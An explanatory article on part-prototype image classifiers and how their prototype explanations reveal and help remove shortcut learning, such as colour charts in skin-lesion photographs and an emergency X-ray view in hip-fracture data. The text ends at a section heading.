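# Using part-prototype explanations to find and correct shortcut learning in pretrained image classifiers

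## Part-prototype classifiers, pretrained backbones and shortcuts

A part-prototype classifier is an image classifier that compares regions of an image with part-prototypes, which are learned examples of object parts, such as the head of a sparrow or the wheel of a car. Its backbone is a neural network, usually pretrained on a large collection of photographs, that turns an image into a grid of feature vectors, one for each region. Its prototype head compares these vectors with the part-prototypes and adds up the evidence for each class. Because the class scores depend only on these comparisons, a person can put the part-prototypes next to the matching regions and follow how a score came about.

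The design matters for safety because neural networks often learn shortcuts. A network trained to detect pneumonia can learn to recognise which hospital took the X-ray, and its accuracy on further scans from the same hospitals will not reveal this. A part-prototype head might reveal it, because the head displays the image patches it matched. Someone who sees the hospital's tag among those patches could then try to remove the model's reliance on it. Whether detection and correction succeed depends a good deal on how the head works and what the backbone learned in pretraining.

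### How ProtoPNet scores an image

In *This Looks Like That*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced the design with a model named ProtoPNet. They tested it on images of car models and on CUB-200-2011, a set of photographs of 200 bird species that papers in this area still report results on in 2026. For the backbone, they used the convolutional layers of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet networks pretrained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs, and added two small layers on top.

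An image of 224 by 224 pixels goes in, and a grid of 7 by 7 feature vectors comes out. Each vector q has 128, 256 or 512 entries, depending on the version, and belongs to one region of the image. The head stores the prototypes, vectors p of the same length, ten for each class and hence 2,000 for the birds. For every prototype and every region it computes the Euclidean distance d between p and q and converts it into a similarity score, the activation:

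act(p, q) = log(d² + 1) − log(d² + ε)

Here ε is a small positive constant that keeps the score finite when p and q coincide. The activation is highest at d = 0, where it equals log(1/ε), and falls towards zero as the vectors move apart. Most of the drop happens at small distances. With ε = 0.0001, for example, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4, and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one of the paper's examples, a photograph of a clay-colored sparrow scores 3.954 against a prototype of that species' head and 1.447 against a prototype of a Brewer's sparrow's head. According to the formula, those scores correspond to squared distances of about 0.02 and 0.3.

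Each prototype now has 49 activations on the image. The head keeps the largest and drops the other 48. It then multiplies each prototype's remaining score by a weight and adds up the results for each class k:

score(k) = Σⱼ w(k, j) · max over q of act(pⱼ, q)

For a red-bellied woodpecker in the test set, the bird's head matched one prototype of its class with a score of 6.499, and its wing matched another with a score of 4.392. The class score is the sum of these and the other prototypes' scores, each multiplied by its weight. A softmax then turns the class scores into probabilities.

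Taking the maximum means that one matching region is enough for a prototype to contribute its full score, wherever that region lies in the image. A metal tag in the corner of a scan can count for as much as a shadow in the middle of the lung.

Before the maximum is taken, a prototype's 49 activations form a small grid. Enlarging this grid to the size of the image gives the activation map, a heat map of where the image resembles the prototype. To draw a box, Chen and colleagues take the smallest rectangle that encloses every pixel at or above the 95th percentile of the map. On a 224 by 224 image, the top five percent is about 2,500 pixels, or a square of about 50 by 50 if they lie close together. The box therefore has a minimum size, however small the decisive detail was. In *Concept-level Debugging of Part-Prototype Networks*, Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2022) describe the full explanation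 of a decision as each prototype's weighted score, its activation map on the image, and the training image it comes from.

### Losses and projection

The last of those components needs explaining, since a vector learned by gradient descent does not come from any image. Chen and colleagues train ProtoPNet in three stages, and the second stage connects each learned vector to an image.

In the first stage they adjust the backbone and the prototypes together, while the weights of the final sum stay fixed: 1 between a prototype and its own class, −0.5 between a prototype and every other class. The quantity they minimise is

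cross-entropy + λ₁ · Clst + λ₂ · Sep

where cross-entropy is the standard penalty for wrong classifications, λ₁ and λ₂ set the relative importance of the two extra terms, and for n training images xᵢ with labels yᵢ

Clst = (1/n) Σᵢ min ‖p − q‖², over prototypes p of class yᵢ and regions q of xᵢ

Sep = −(1/n) Σᵢ min ‖p − q‖², over prototypes p of all other classes and regions q of xᵢ

The clustering loss Clst falls when every training image has at least one region close to at least one prototype of its own class. The separation loss Sep has a minus sign, so it falls when every region of the image is far from every prototype of the other classes. Together, the two losses cluster the feature vectors around the prototypes of their class. Any visual pattern that recurs in the images of one class and is absent from the others lowers both losses, whether it is part of the bird, such as a wing bar,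 or unrelated to it, such as a photographer's watermark.

The second stage is projection. Each prototype moves to the nearest feature vector that any region of any training image of its class produces:

p ← the q closest to p, over all regions of all training images of p's class

After projection, the prototype is the feature vector of a real patch, so the patch can be displayed without guessing which image it came from. Projection can reduce accuracy because it moves the prototypes away from where training put them. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct prediction stays correct if the prototypes move only slightly and the top two class scores are far enough apart. This guarantee is weaker than it might seem, because with ten prototypes per class it requires a gap of at least about 14 between those scores, and it also assumes that the negative weights are zero.

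In the third stage, the backbone and prototypes stay fixed and only the final weights change, with a penalty that drives the weights between each prototype and classes other than its own towards zero. This removes most reasoning of the form "not a sparrow, therefore a finch", which people find awkward to follow. The three stages can be repeated in a cycle. Chen and colleagues also prune prototypes whose nearest training patches come from a mixture of classes, because they noticed that these prototypes usually show background. This rule doesn't catch a background that occurs with only one class.

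### PIP-Net and the option of no answer

In 2023 Nauta, Schlötterer and colleagues introduced a later variant, *PIP-Net*, objecting that ProtoPNet's training ties prototypes to classes too early. In their example, a cartoon dataset shows two children who are happy if the picture contains a sun or a dog and sad otherwise. Losses that only group images by class can produce a single prototype for both suns and dogs, which look nothing alike to a person.

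PIP-Net uses each entry of the backbone's feature vector as a prototype instead of keeping a separate list of prototype vectors, which gives 768 prototypes with the ConvNeXt-tiny backbone. At every region, a softmax across the entries makes them sum to one, ideally with one prototype at 1 and the rest at 0. The grid is also finer, 26 by 26 for ConvNeXt, because Nauta and colleagues changed the step size of the last layers. Each prototype's presence score, between 0 and 1, is its maximum over all regions.

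These prototypes first take shape without any labels, a procedure known as self-supervised learning. The team makes two altered versions of each image (other colours, another crop) and trains the backbone to assign matching patches to the same prototype. The alignment loss is

L_A = −(1/HW) Σ log(z′ · z″)

over the H by W regions, where z′ and z″ are the softmaxed vectors of the same patch in the two versions. It reaches zero only if both versions hand the patch entirely to one and the same prototype. A backbone could meet that condition by using a single prototype for everything, so a second loss penalises any prototype that appears nowhere in a batch of images. After ten epochs of this, Nauta and colleagues add the class labels and train the whole model for another sixty, backbone included.

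The resulting classifier is a scoring sheet in which a class gets points for each of its prototypes present in the image and none otherwise. The weights between prototypes and classes cannot be negative, and more than 99 percent of them end up at zero. On the bird images, the ConvNeXt version uses 495 prototypes in total but only about four for the predicted class in any one decision, whereas ProtoPNet's explanation lists 2,000. If no relevant prototype is present, every class scores close to zero and the model abstains. ProtoPNet cannot abstain in this way because its softmax probabilities always add up to one. A model trained on a cat-and-dog dataset, with thresholds that accept 95 percent of ordinary photographs from that dataset, wrongly accepted 0.9 percent of car images and 12.9 percent of bird images.

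Abstention helps with images that contain nothing familiar, but it would not help with an image whose only familiar item is a watermark if the model has a prototype for the watermark and gives it weight. PIP-Net also does not use projection. It illustrates each prototype with the patches that activate it most strongly. In *ProtoQuant*, Janusz, Wróbel and colleagues (2026) consider it a defect that such prototypes need not correspond to any patch in the training data.

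### Fine-tuned and frozen backbones

ProtoPNet and PIP-Net both fine-tune the backbone, updating its weights while they train the head. The alternative is to freeze the backbone and train only the head.

In either case the head gets most of its accuracy from the backbone. Pretraining has already produced features that distinguish many kinds of object, and the head only has to find useful points in that feature space and weight them. The fair comparison is therefore with a black-box classifier on the same backbone. The published figures below are percentages of test images classified correctly.

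| Head | Images | Backbone | Treatment of the backbone | With prototype head | Black box |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | birds, cropped | VGG-19 | fine-tuned with the head | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ProtoPNet | birds, cropped | DenseNet-121 | fine-tuned with the head | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| ProtoPNet | birds, cropped | ResNet-152 | fine-tuned with the head | 78.0 | 81.5 |
| PIP-Net | PartImageNet (158 classes) | ConvNeXt | fine-tuned with the head | 85 | 91 |
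| ProtoQuant | birds, cropped | ConvNeXt-Tiny | tuned on bird labels, then frozen | 87.6 | 88.4 |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ResNet-50 | pretrained on ImageNet, then frozen | 77.9 | 80.9 |
| ProtoQuant | ImageNet | ConvNeXt-Large | pretrained on ImageNet, then frozen | 82.9 | 84.1 |

The gaps are mostly small, and with VGG-19 the prototype head scores higher. The largest shortfall is PIP-Net's six points on PartImageNet, in a run that Nauta and colleagues say they had not tuned for accuracy. For the ProtoPNet rows, Chen and colleagues trained and tested on images cropped to the bird, which removes most of the background that a model could use as a shortcut. On full images, their VGG-19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 models reached 72.7, 74.4 and 75.7 percent, between four and six points below the cropped versions.

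A "frozen" backbone may or may not have been trained on the target labels before its weights were fixed. Janusz and colleagues present ProtoQuant, which matches each region against a learned vocabulary of feature vectors, as a head that needs no backbone tuning. But Pardyl, Gairola and colleagues (2026) point out in *DisParQ* that, for the bird and car datasets, the backbone had been trained on the target labels before it was frozen. Such a backbone keeps whatever it learned from the task data, including shortcuts. To see how the heads perform without that training, Pardyl and colleagues put them on DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained on images alone. A linear classifier on the output of ProtoQuant then reached 84.9 percent accuracy on the birds, and one on the output of PIP-Net reached 88.9 percent, compared with 90.4 percent for DINOv2's own summary of the image. So the general-purpose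 features also support near-black-box accuracy, at least on birds.

Fine-tuning the backbone can also improve classification while making the prototypes correspond less well to anything a person would name. Pardyl and colleagues ran ProtoQuant's first stage on PartImageNet with and without first fine-tuning the backbone on the labels. Fine-tuning raised the accuracy of a linear classifier from 85.2 to 89.1 percent, but it lowered the purity of the prototypes (roughly, how reliably each prototype matches one kind of labelled part) from 82.1 to 61.2, and the overlap between prototype regions and the outlines of real parts from 33.7 to 9.3.

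However, a frozen backbone tends to spread the useful information across many prototypes, which makes more work for someone who has to read them one by one. With its full vocabulary, ProtoQuant scored 87.76 percent on the birds, but when Janusz and colleagues allowed only the ten heaviest prototypes for each class, accuracy dropped to 67.21 percent. A pruned and further tuned version kept 86.07 percent with ten. Freezing does save computation. It cut ProtoQuant's training epoch from 22.0 to 11.5 seconds, and *DINO-QPM (2026)* notes that with a frozen DINOv2 the features can be computed once, in advance.

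*From Image Latent Space to Fuzzy Rules (2026)* observes that when the backbone and prototypes are trained together, the quality of the prototypes cannot be separated from the adaptation of the backbone. In a shortcut study, this means that if a suspicious prototype disappears after retraining, the head may have stopped matching that feature, or the backbone may have stopped producing it. With a frozen backbone, only the first explanation is possible.

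### Shortcuts and core features

A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not under the conditions where the model should work. Several papers on prototypes call it a confounder. A core feature belongs to the object or disease that the label names.

The definition of a shortcut follows *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), which illustrates it with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same arrangement but performed no better than chance when the shapes appeared elsewhere, because it had learned their positions instead of their shapes. Exposing the shortcut requires test images in which position no longer predicts shape, because the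 shortcut also works on images drawn from the same source as the training images.

Animal photographs and medical images can also contain shortcuts. Suppose that in a collection of bird photographs, nearly all the ducks and gulls appear over water and nearly all the woodpeckers and sparrows appear in front of trees. Bill shape is a core feature, and the water is a shortcut. Geirhos and colleagues describe a real case in which a pneumonia classifier did well on X-rays from several hospitals but surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan, which helped it predict pneumonia because the rate of pneumonia differs between hospitals. Skin-lesion photographs would contain a shortcut if clinicians had placed a colour chart beside harmless moles more often than beside melanomas. The chart would then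 predict "benign", although a dermatologist would want the model to use the lesion's border and pigment.

In the bird example, the background is not clearly a shortcut, because ducks do live on water. For a survey camera that will only ever point at one lake, it may be perfectly good evidence. Geirhos and colleagues concede that the intended solution is "in the eye of the beholder". *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective (2026)*, which notes that the field still has no unified formal definition, uses a stricter test. It counts a feature as core if any two inputs share its value exactly when they share the label. But the result depends on which inputs are included, and in a training set with no gull on land, water would pass the test. Someone therefore has to specify where the model is meant to work, because inspecting the training data can't determine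 that.

Networks can also rely on a shortcut when it is not the better predictor. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning (2023)* separates how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is, meaning how readily a network picks it up. It finds that commonly used vision networks can rely on non-core features more than their predictive value justifies.

Shortcuts reach a part-prototype classifier from two sources. One is the task data, as in all three examples above. For instance, the tag goes with the diagnosis in the images used to train the classifier. The other is the pretraining data, from which the backbone may already have learned to represent a cow and its meadow together, or to describe objects by texture rather than shape, as Geirhos and colleagues report for standard networks. They argue that larger datasets do not solve this, because systematic biases persist even in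 very large ones. An inherited shortcut is one that the head takes over from the backbone's features, whichever source it came from. The two sources can also combine. A general-purpose backbone that represents water well has no shortcut about gulls, but a head trained on images of gulls at sea can very easily learn one from its features.

A model can encode a shortcut without using it. The shortcut is encoded if it can be read from the backbone's features, for instance by training a simple classifier on them to predict the hospital. The model uses the shortcut if changing it changes the prediction. An intervention test checks for this by adding, removing or swapping the suspected feature in an image and measuring the effect. The pneumonia network's features could be used to predict the hospital, which shows only that the hospital was encoded. The network's poor results at new hospitals suggest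 that it also used this information, but new hospitals differ in other ways too. Erasing the metal token from the scans would be a more direct test.

In principle, the backbone of a part-prototype classifier can encode a confounder without the confounder affecting the prediction. Bontempelli and colleagues' key observation is that a confounder influences the output only if the prototypes recognise it. This must be true because the class scores are computed from the prototype activations, so anything the backbone encodes can affect the prediction only by changing some prototype's activation. But that prototype need not look like the confounder, such as a tag or a stretch of water. A feature vector on a bird's wing may also carry information about the bird's surroundings, so the water could affect the prediction through a prototype that people see as a wing.

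## Why a prototype head should reveal its shortcuts, and where it has

Showing people a classifier's prototypes will therefore not always help them find a shortcut. Still, there is a serious argument that it usually should. It has five premises:

1. The head computes the class scores only from the prototype activations.
2. So a shortcut that changes a class score must change at least one activation.
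3. The patches on display for a prototype show what its activation responds to.
4. A person who sees those patches recognises the shortcut.
5. Changing or removing that prototype ends the model's reliance on the shortcut.

Bontempelli and colleagues make the key observation about confounders that is set out in premises 1 and 2. They add that confounders "end up appearing as part-prototypes" and that users with enough expertise and motivation can easily point these out, which is roughly the content of premises 3 and 4. They are more doubtful about premise 5, at least when the correction is just deleting a prototype.

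Premises 1 and 2 follow from the design of the head. The other three depend on the images, the backbone and the viewer, so they can hold for one dataset but not another.

### What the architecture guarantees

Once training ends, the weights that turn activations into class scores stay fixed. Take an image x and a copy x′ that differs only in the suspected shortcut, such as a photograph of a mole without and with a colour chart beside it. If aⱼ(x) is the activation of prototype j on image x, after taking the maximum over regions, then

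score(k, x′) − score(k, x) = Σⱼ w(k, j) · (aⱼ(x′) − aⱼ(x))

A chart that changes the score must therefore change the activation of at least one prototype with a non-zero weight, whatever the backbone.

Because PIP-Net's weights are non-negative, a chart can turn a malignant prediction into a benign one only by raising an activation that counts towards "benign" or lowering one that counts towards "malignant".

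But the equation doesn't limit how the change is spread over the prototypes. Suppose the chart raises the benign score by 3 points. One prototype with a weight of 1 could have gained all 3, in which case its patches would probably show charts. Or ten prototypes, each with a weight of 1, could have gained 0.3 each while still matching most strongly on skin, in which case there would be no chart prototype to find.

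Skin prototypes can respond to a chart because a region's feature vector in existing part-prototype models can draw on the entire image, as *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (Carmichael, Lohit and colleagues, 2024) argues. *MedicalPatchNet* (Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by cutting each chest X-ray into 64 square patches, running each patch through the backbone separately and averaging the scores. A metal marker in the corner then cannot influence the score of a patch over the lung. On a large X-ray dataset, MedicalPatchNet ranked sick above healthy almost as well as the same backbone applied to whole images, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.907 compared with 0.908 (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 a random one). However, MedicalPatchNet has no prototypes, so it shows where the evidence lies but doesn't show similar examples from the training data.

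The patches that illustrate a prototype's activation are only examples of images where the activation was high, and a person still has to work out what they have in common. Reviews of the field sometimes overlook this difference between the activation and the patches. *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* (2026) reasons that explanatory evidence in a prototype model is causally linked to the decision because the activations directly determine the prediction, which is true of the activations themselves but not of the patches. *Self-eXplainable AI for Medical Image Analysis* (2024), a survey, warns that a prototype can obscure whether colour, texture or shape makes it relevant.

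### PIP-Net on four medical datasets

Nauta, Hegeman and colleagues (2023) put the whole argument into practice in *Interpreting and Correcting Medical Image Classification with PIP-Net*, from inspecting prototypes to disabling them. They used a ConvNeXt-tiny backbone pretrained on ImageNet and fine-tuned it on each of four datasets. The grid was 13 by 13, coarser than in the original PIP-Net. They trained for about 2,000 update steps without labels, then about 10,000 with labels.

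Two of the datasets are public. ISIC contains photographs of skin lesions, and MURA contains X-rays of shoulders, arms and hands that radiologists labelled normal or abnormal. The other two, HIP and ANKLE, are fracture datasets from a Dutch hospital group. In the table, "positive" means malignant, abnormal or fractured, and the accuracies are percentages.

| Dataset | Training images, positive / negative | Accuracy | On positive images | On negative images | Prototypes in use | Prototypes found per test image |
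|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC | 2,192 / 16,998 | 94.1 | 67.0 | 97.7 | 119 | 13.8 |
| MURA | 14,873 / 21,935 | 82.1 | 72.0 | 91.3 | 75 | 7.6 |
| HIP | 3,468 / 4,080 | 94.0 | 94.9 | 93.2 | 99 | 7.4 |
| ANKLE | 12,233 / 8,602 | 77.3 | 76.9 | 77.8 | 29 | 2.5 |

The overall accuracy on ISIC makes the model look better than it is. The test set has 2,736 benign images and 361 malignant ones, so a classifier that always answered "benign" would score 88.3 percent.

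Nauta and colleagues call accuracy on malignant images "specificity" and accuracy on benign images "sensitivity", which reverses the usual medical meaning. This affects their comparison of PIP-Net with a black-box classifier that had a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.75. Those figures come from an earlier paper, *Uncovering and Correcting Shortcut Learning in Machine Learning Models* (Nauta, Walsh and colleagues, 2021), which uses the terms in their usual sense. Matched by class, the black box recognised 90 percent of malignant lesions and 75 percent of benign ones, while PIP-Net recognised 67 and 98 percent. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues had set the black box's threshold to catch more cancers, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the later paper's description of the results as "comparable" is too generous, because PIP-Net missed a third of the cancers.

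### Adding and removing colour charts

Colour charts, elliptical coloured patches placed beside the lesion to calibrate colours, are a real shortcut in ISIC. In the version that Nauta, Walsh and colleagues downloaded, 8,973 of the 19,298 benign images contained a chart, and none of the 2,506 malignant images did. A classifier could label every image with a chart correctly without using the lesion.

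Nauta, Walsh and colleagues tested whether a classifier did this by cutting charts out of benign images and pasting them into malignant ones. They discarded the images in which a chart covered part of the lesion, which left 361 of the 492 malignant test images, and compared the classifier's predictions before and after pasting.

Their classifier was a VGG16 network pretrained on ImageNet, with its convolutional layers frozen and only the final layers trained on skin images. It recognised 88.6 percent of the 361 malignant lesions in the original photographs, but 19.1 percent after they pasted charts into the images. They also ran the test in reverse, replacing the charts in benign images with computer-generated skin. Without the charts, the classifier still recognised 78.8 percent of these lesions as benign, down from 99.9 percent.

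A pasted chart also covers some skin, and the missing skin might have caused the errors. To check, the researchers filled the same area with generated skin instead of a chart. The large drops did not occur, so the charts themselves were responsible.

The researchers also replaced all the charts in the training images with generated skin and retrained the classifier, so that it could no longer learn that charts go with benign lesions. Pasting charts into malignant images still cut its accuracy on those images from 83.9 to 51.2 percent. The researchers suspect this happened because the retrained classifier had never seen anything like the charts. A drop in accuracy in an intervention test can therefore come from a learned association or from a reaction to something unfamiliar, and the two are hard to tell apart in a black box.

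### Disabling the chart prototypes

With a prototype head, a researcher can separate the two effects by switching off the prototypes that match charts and repeating the test. To find those prototypes in PIP-Net, Nauta and colleagues used existing masks that mark where the charts are. They counted a prototype as chart-related if, among the patches where its presence score exceeded 0.1, at least 20 percent overlapped with a chart. They then set the weights of the 43 prototypes that met this rule to zero, without retraining, and tested the original and modified models on the same 361 malignant images with pasted charts.

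| Test images | Original PIP-Net, % correct | Chart prototypes disabled, % correct |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 94.1 | 93.5 |
| Benign with a chart | 100.0 | 99.9 |
| Benign without a chart | 95.6 | 93.8 |
| Malignant, original photographs | 67.0 | 69.3 |
| Malignant with a chart pasted in | 9.1 | 65.7 |

When charts were pasted into the images, the number of malignant lesions the original model recognised fell from about 242 to 33. Disabling the prototypes that match charts raised it to about 237, with the charts still there. This near-complete recovery shows that the charts did most of their damage through those prototypes, as the argument predicts.

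In one example, an image of a malignant lesion with a chart pasted in, the original model gives 271.7 points for benign and 48.1 for malignant. Removing the chart prototypes lowers the benign score to 0.2 and leaves the malignant score at 48.1, so the original model had already detected the evidence of malignancy, but the chart added enough points for benign to outweigh it.

Pasted charts still lower the repaired model's result from 69.3 percent on the unaltered photographs to 65.7 percent, a drop of 3.6 percentage points, or about 13 lesions. Nauta and colleagues instead compare the repaired model's 65.7 percent with the original model's 67.0 percent, but its own 69.3 percent is the better baseline. The remaining effect may come from the charts' influence on other prototypes or from the unfamiliar combination of a chart and a malignant lesion.

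The repair also changed accuracy on images without charts, raising it by 2.3 points on malignant photographs and lowering it by 1.8 points on benign ones. Disabling a prototype that responded only to charts could not have caused these changes, because it would have had no activation on these images. So at least some of the 43 prototypes also respond to something else. The 20 percent rule allows this, since up to four fifths of a chart-related prototype's patches can lie elsewhere in the image.

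The paper's prototype counts are not fully consistent. Nauta and colleagues report 119 prototypes for ISIC in their results for all four datasets, but their account of the repair starts with 113 and ends with 75. That is a reduction of 38, although the rule selected 43. Perhaps five of the selected prototypes already had zero weight, but the researchers do not say so. The accuracy figures are the same either way.

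The skin experiment strongly supports the claims that chart prototypes existed and that the model's reliance on charts mostly ran through them. It is much weaker evidence that a person would have discovered the problem, because the researchers already knew about the charts and used a rule based on masks to pick out the prototypes. They suggest that without masks someone could have checked the 119 prototypes by hand, which seems feasible for an object as conspicuous as a colour chart. The dataset may also contain subtler shortcuts. Nauta, Walsh and colleagues came across a few images in which painting over ruler markings lowered the predicted probability of cancer, and they note that rulers appear more often beside malignant lesions.

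### An X-ray view for patients who cannot stand

Nobody had a list of known shortcuts for the hip X-rays. Nauta and colleagues discovered one by looking at the prototypes, where 20 of the 42 that counted towards "fracture" activated only on one view. Staff take this view in the emergency room when a patient cannot move, and it is not part of a standard outpatient examination. The edge of the bed is visible in some of the images. Someone who cannot move after a fall is quite likely to have a broken hip, so a model can predict the label from the view without finding the fracture.

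The researchers disabled the 20 prototypes the same way as the chart prototypes. For roughly half of the images with that view, both class scores were then zero. In their example, the fracture score fell from 121.0 to zero. Because PIP-Net's weights cannot be negative, a zero score means that none of the 22 remaining fracture prototypes was noticeably present in those images.

Nauta and colleagues take the zeros as a sign that the model had learned a shortcut and had based some of its decisions on the view alone. That is plausible but not proven, because disabling the 20 prototypes would also have removed the score if they had been detecting fractures as they appear from that angle. Prototypes tied to one view can be legitimate. In the ANKLE dataset, one prototype for "no fracture" matches the joint between the shin bones and the ankle bone only in images taken from the front, and another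 matches the same place in images from the side. The researchers reasonably regard both as medically sensible.

An intervention test could help, but a camera angle cannot be added to an existing X-ray. A practical alternative would be to compare patients with and without fractures within the emergency view. The 20 prototypes would be responding to the view if they activated equally strongly in both groups, and probably to the bone if they activated mainly in patients with fractures. The paper does not report this comparison, so the evidence for a shortcut is weaker than for the colour charts.

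Some of the other hip prototypes are ambiguous too. The most important prototype for "fracture" consistently matches the joint where the head of the thigh bone meets its socket, although the fracture is often slightly lower. Nauta and colleagues, who had a trauma surgeon's advice, suggest that white lines in the patches might be signs of arthritis and bone degeneration, which become more common with age, as do hip fractures. A doctor could call that a risk factor if the model is supposed to estimate risk, or a shortcut if it is supposed to find the break. *Personalized Interpretability* (2025), which builds on PIP-Net, reports that users frequently encounter prototypes that don't show a clear concept.

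### Why one repair kept the answers and the other lost them

After the repair, the skin model was still 99.9 percent accurate on benign images with charts, although the average number of relevant prototypes present in them fell from 13.6 to 2.6. It had learned the remaining prototypes because more than half of the benign training images had no chart, and it could only separate these from malignant images by learning something about the lesions. It could then apply the same lesion prototypes to the images with charts.

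The emergency view probably weakened the training signal for learning about the bone. If nearly every image with that view shows a fracture, recognising the view already gives a low loss, and a fracture prototype would lower it only slightly. PIP-Net is also trained to use few prototypes, which tends to remove redundant evidence. Bontempelli and colleagues describe the same problem in ProtoPNet, where a model trained with a strong confounder relies mainly on the confounded prototype, and the remaining prototypes are of low quality and have low weights.

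It also matters whether the shortcut can be separated from the medical evidence. A chart is a separate object beside the lesion, so a prototype can match the chart without matching the lesion. But the view affects how every bone in the image looks. Even if the 20 hip prototypes responded partly to the view, they may also have carried information about the fracture, and setting their weights to zero would have removed both.

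The charts may also have been an unusually easy case because of the lesions they appear beside. When Nauta, Walsh and colleagues replaced the charts with generated skin, their black-box classifier recognised 78.8 percent of those lesions as benign, compared with 53.7 percent of the benign lesions that never had a chart. They suggest that charts may occur more often beside clearly benign lesions. If so, PIP-Net lost its shortcut on the images that were easiest to classify without it.

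In the clinic, a score of zero is better than a confident answer based on the edge of a bed, because the doctor can see that the model has found nothing. It is still a bad outcome, since the patients without an answer come from the group most likely to have a broken hip. Other ways of removing prototypes, including retraining afterwards, may recover more of the answers or bring the shortcut back.

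### Tags that the model learned and did not need

PIP-Net's label-free training stage also illustrates the difference between encoding a feature and using it. Nauta and colleagues found that some of the prototypes learned in this stage on the X-ray datasets matched markers, tags and background. After training with labels, these prototypes had no relevance to either class.

After the label-free stage, the model encoded the tags, since an activation showed whether a tag was present. The finished classifier gave those activations zero weight, but a tag could still affect the scores by changing the activation of another prototype. To rule that out, researchers would have to erase the tags and check whether the scores stayed the same.

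Whether a classifier uses a tag depends on how well the tag predicts the label in the training data, and on what other features are available. On MURA, a prototype for rotated text counted towards "normal". Wienholt and colleagues mention two chest X-ray networks, one for pneumonia and one for COVID-19, that relied on laterality markers, the small metal letters that show which side of the patient is left or right. A list of everything the backbone has encoded would therefore include many features that are harmless in one dataset and serious shortcuts in another.

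Unused prototypes are still worth inspecting because they show what is in the data. In the HIP dataset, one revealed that a few images had text in the upper right corner. Nauta and colleagues point out that such a check could catch personal details that should not be in an anonymised dataset.

On the ankle images, a prototype for casts and splints did count towards "fracture". Patients with a cast have already been diagnosed, and the hospital had meant to exclude such follow-up images. The researchers recommend removing images that contain the prototype, so that the cast cannot become a shortcut. But the prototype also activated on a few images of soft tissue, so automatic removal would discard some valid images. Chest X-rays have a similar problem, because they can show treatment that follows the diagnosis. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) uses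 an AI agent to audit the features of a chest X-ray model, and lists chest drains among the spurious cues for a collapsed lung, along with electrodes, image borders and burned-in text.

Whether a prototype is a shortcut depends on the task, as the metal in MURA images shows. Most of the important prototypes for "abnormal" match plates, screws and artificial shoulder joints. MURA's labels count such hardware as abnormal, so the metal is a core feature here, but in a model meant to find new fractures the same prototypes would be shortcuts. The metal also helped Nauta and colleagues find a labelling error, an image with metal in the hand that MURA lists as normal.

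### Later medical studies

Several later studies also found suspicious prototypes by inspection, but they provide less evidence about whether the models relied on a shortcut. In *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (2024), all three kinds of prototype model trained on mammograms had prototypes for normal tissue and for the black background around the breast. Some of these were among the most strongly activated prototypes for individual images. In PIP-Net, the prototypes for benign findings lay outside the region that radiologists had marked. This could be a shortcut or a reasonable way to recognise a breast that otherwise looks healthy.

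*Pseudo-class part prototype networks for interpretable breast cancer classification* (2024) describes a ProtoPNet that classifies microscope images of breast tissue as benign or malignant. With one prototype per class, it reached about 85 percent accuracy, although the malignant prototype showed medically irrelevant tissue. With two per class, accuracy remained fairly high, although three of the four prototypes were irrelevant. With ten per class, eight in each class were duplicates, and the malignant prototypes were still irrelevant.

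The design of the head allows three explanations for such a result. The irrelevant tissue might predict cancer in this dataset, which would make it a shortcut. The prototype might respond to something other than what its patch appears to show. Or the model might rely almost entirely on the benign prototype, predicting "malignant" whenever the benign activation is low. Altering the images or setting the malignant prototype's weights to zero would help distinguish these explanations.

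In *Prototype-Based Multiple Instance Learning for Gigapixel Whole Slide Image Classification*, Sun, van Midden and colleagues (2025) went further and attempted a repair. They used two sets of tissue slides, Camelyon16 for breast cancer that has spread and PANDA for prostate cancer. They kept the backbone, pretrained on pathology images, frozen and trained a sparse autoencoder on top of it. This small network rewrites each feature vector as a combination of a few entries from a long list, and they call these entries concepts. They illustrated each concept with the ten patches that activated it most strongly, much as PIP-Net does with its prototypes. The class score is again a weighted sum of the concept activations, here added up over all the patches of a slide.

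Of 2,048 possible concepts, 74 became active on the 7.7 million training patches. With a pathologist's help, the researchers linked five of them to artefacts. Three of the ten concepts that contributed most on PANDA showed blur or tissue edges and had no diagnostic content. The researchers set the artefact concepts and other irrelevant concepts to zero and retrained the classifier. Accuracy on PANDA stayed at 91.6 percent, while the area under the ROC curve (AUC) fell from 0.970 to 0.964. On Camelyon16, accuracy rose from 90.7 to 92.6 percent and AUC fell from 0.918 to 0.913.

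The new classifier could not use the deleted concepts, since their values were zero from the start. But Sun and colleagues go beyond their evidence when they say that the method can eliminate reliance on irrelevant information, because blur may also affect concepts that remain in the model. According to the pathologist, only 75 percent of the concepts found on Camelyon16 and 86 percent of those on PANDA captured a single pathology feature. The unchanged accuracy doesn't show that the reliance is gone either, because a shortcut would work as well as before on slides from the same source. A simple test would be to blur some slides on purpose and compare the predictions before and after the repair.

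Researchers at the hospital group that supplied the hip images have since built an interface that lets clinicians accept or reject PIP-Net's explanations and mark corrections on the X-ray. Geerdink, Zhao and colleagues report in *Developing Interactive Systems for Enhanced Communication and Feedback* (2025) that most users were satisfied with the interface and especially liked a function that finds similar training images. Some clinicians marked areas too large and imprecise to be useful for further training. All the users judged YOLO, a widely used object-detection model included for comparison, to be better than PIP-Net at both classifying the fractures and explaining the result.

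## When the displayed patch is not what the prototype responds to

Premise 3 of the argument for prototype heads is that the patches displayed for a prototype show people what its activation responds to. This can be false in three ways. The activation may depend on pixels outside the marked region. The match may depend on a property that people barely notice, such as how heavily the image is compressed. Or the prototype may respond to the displayed part in combination with a shortcut, so that the patch shows only some of what activates it.

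### How much of the image a feature vector covers

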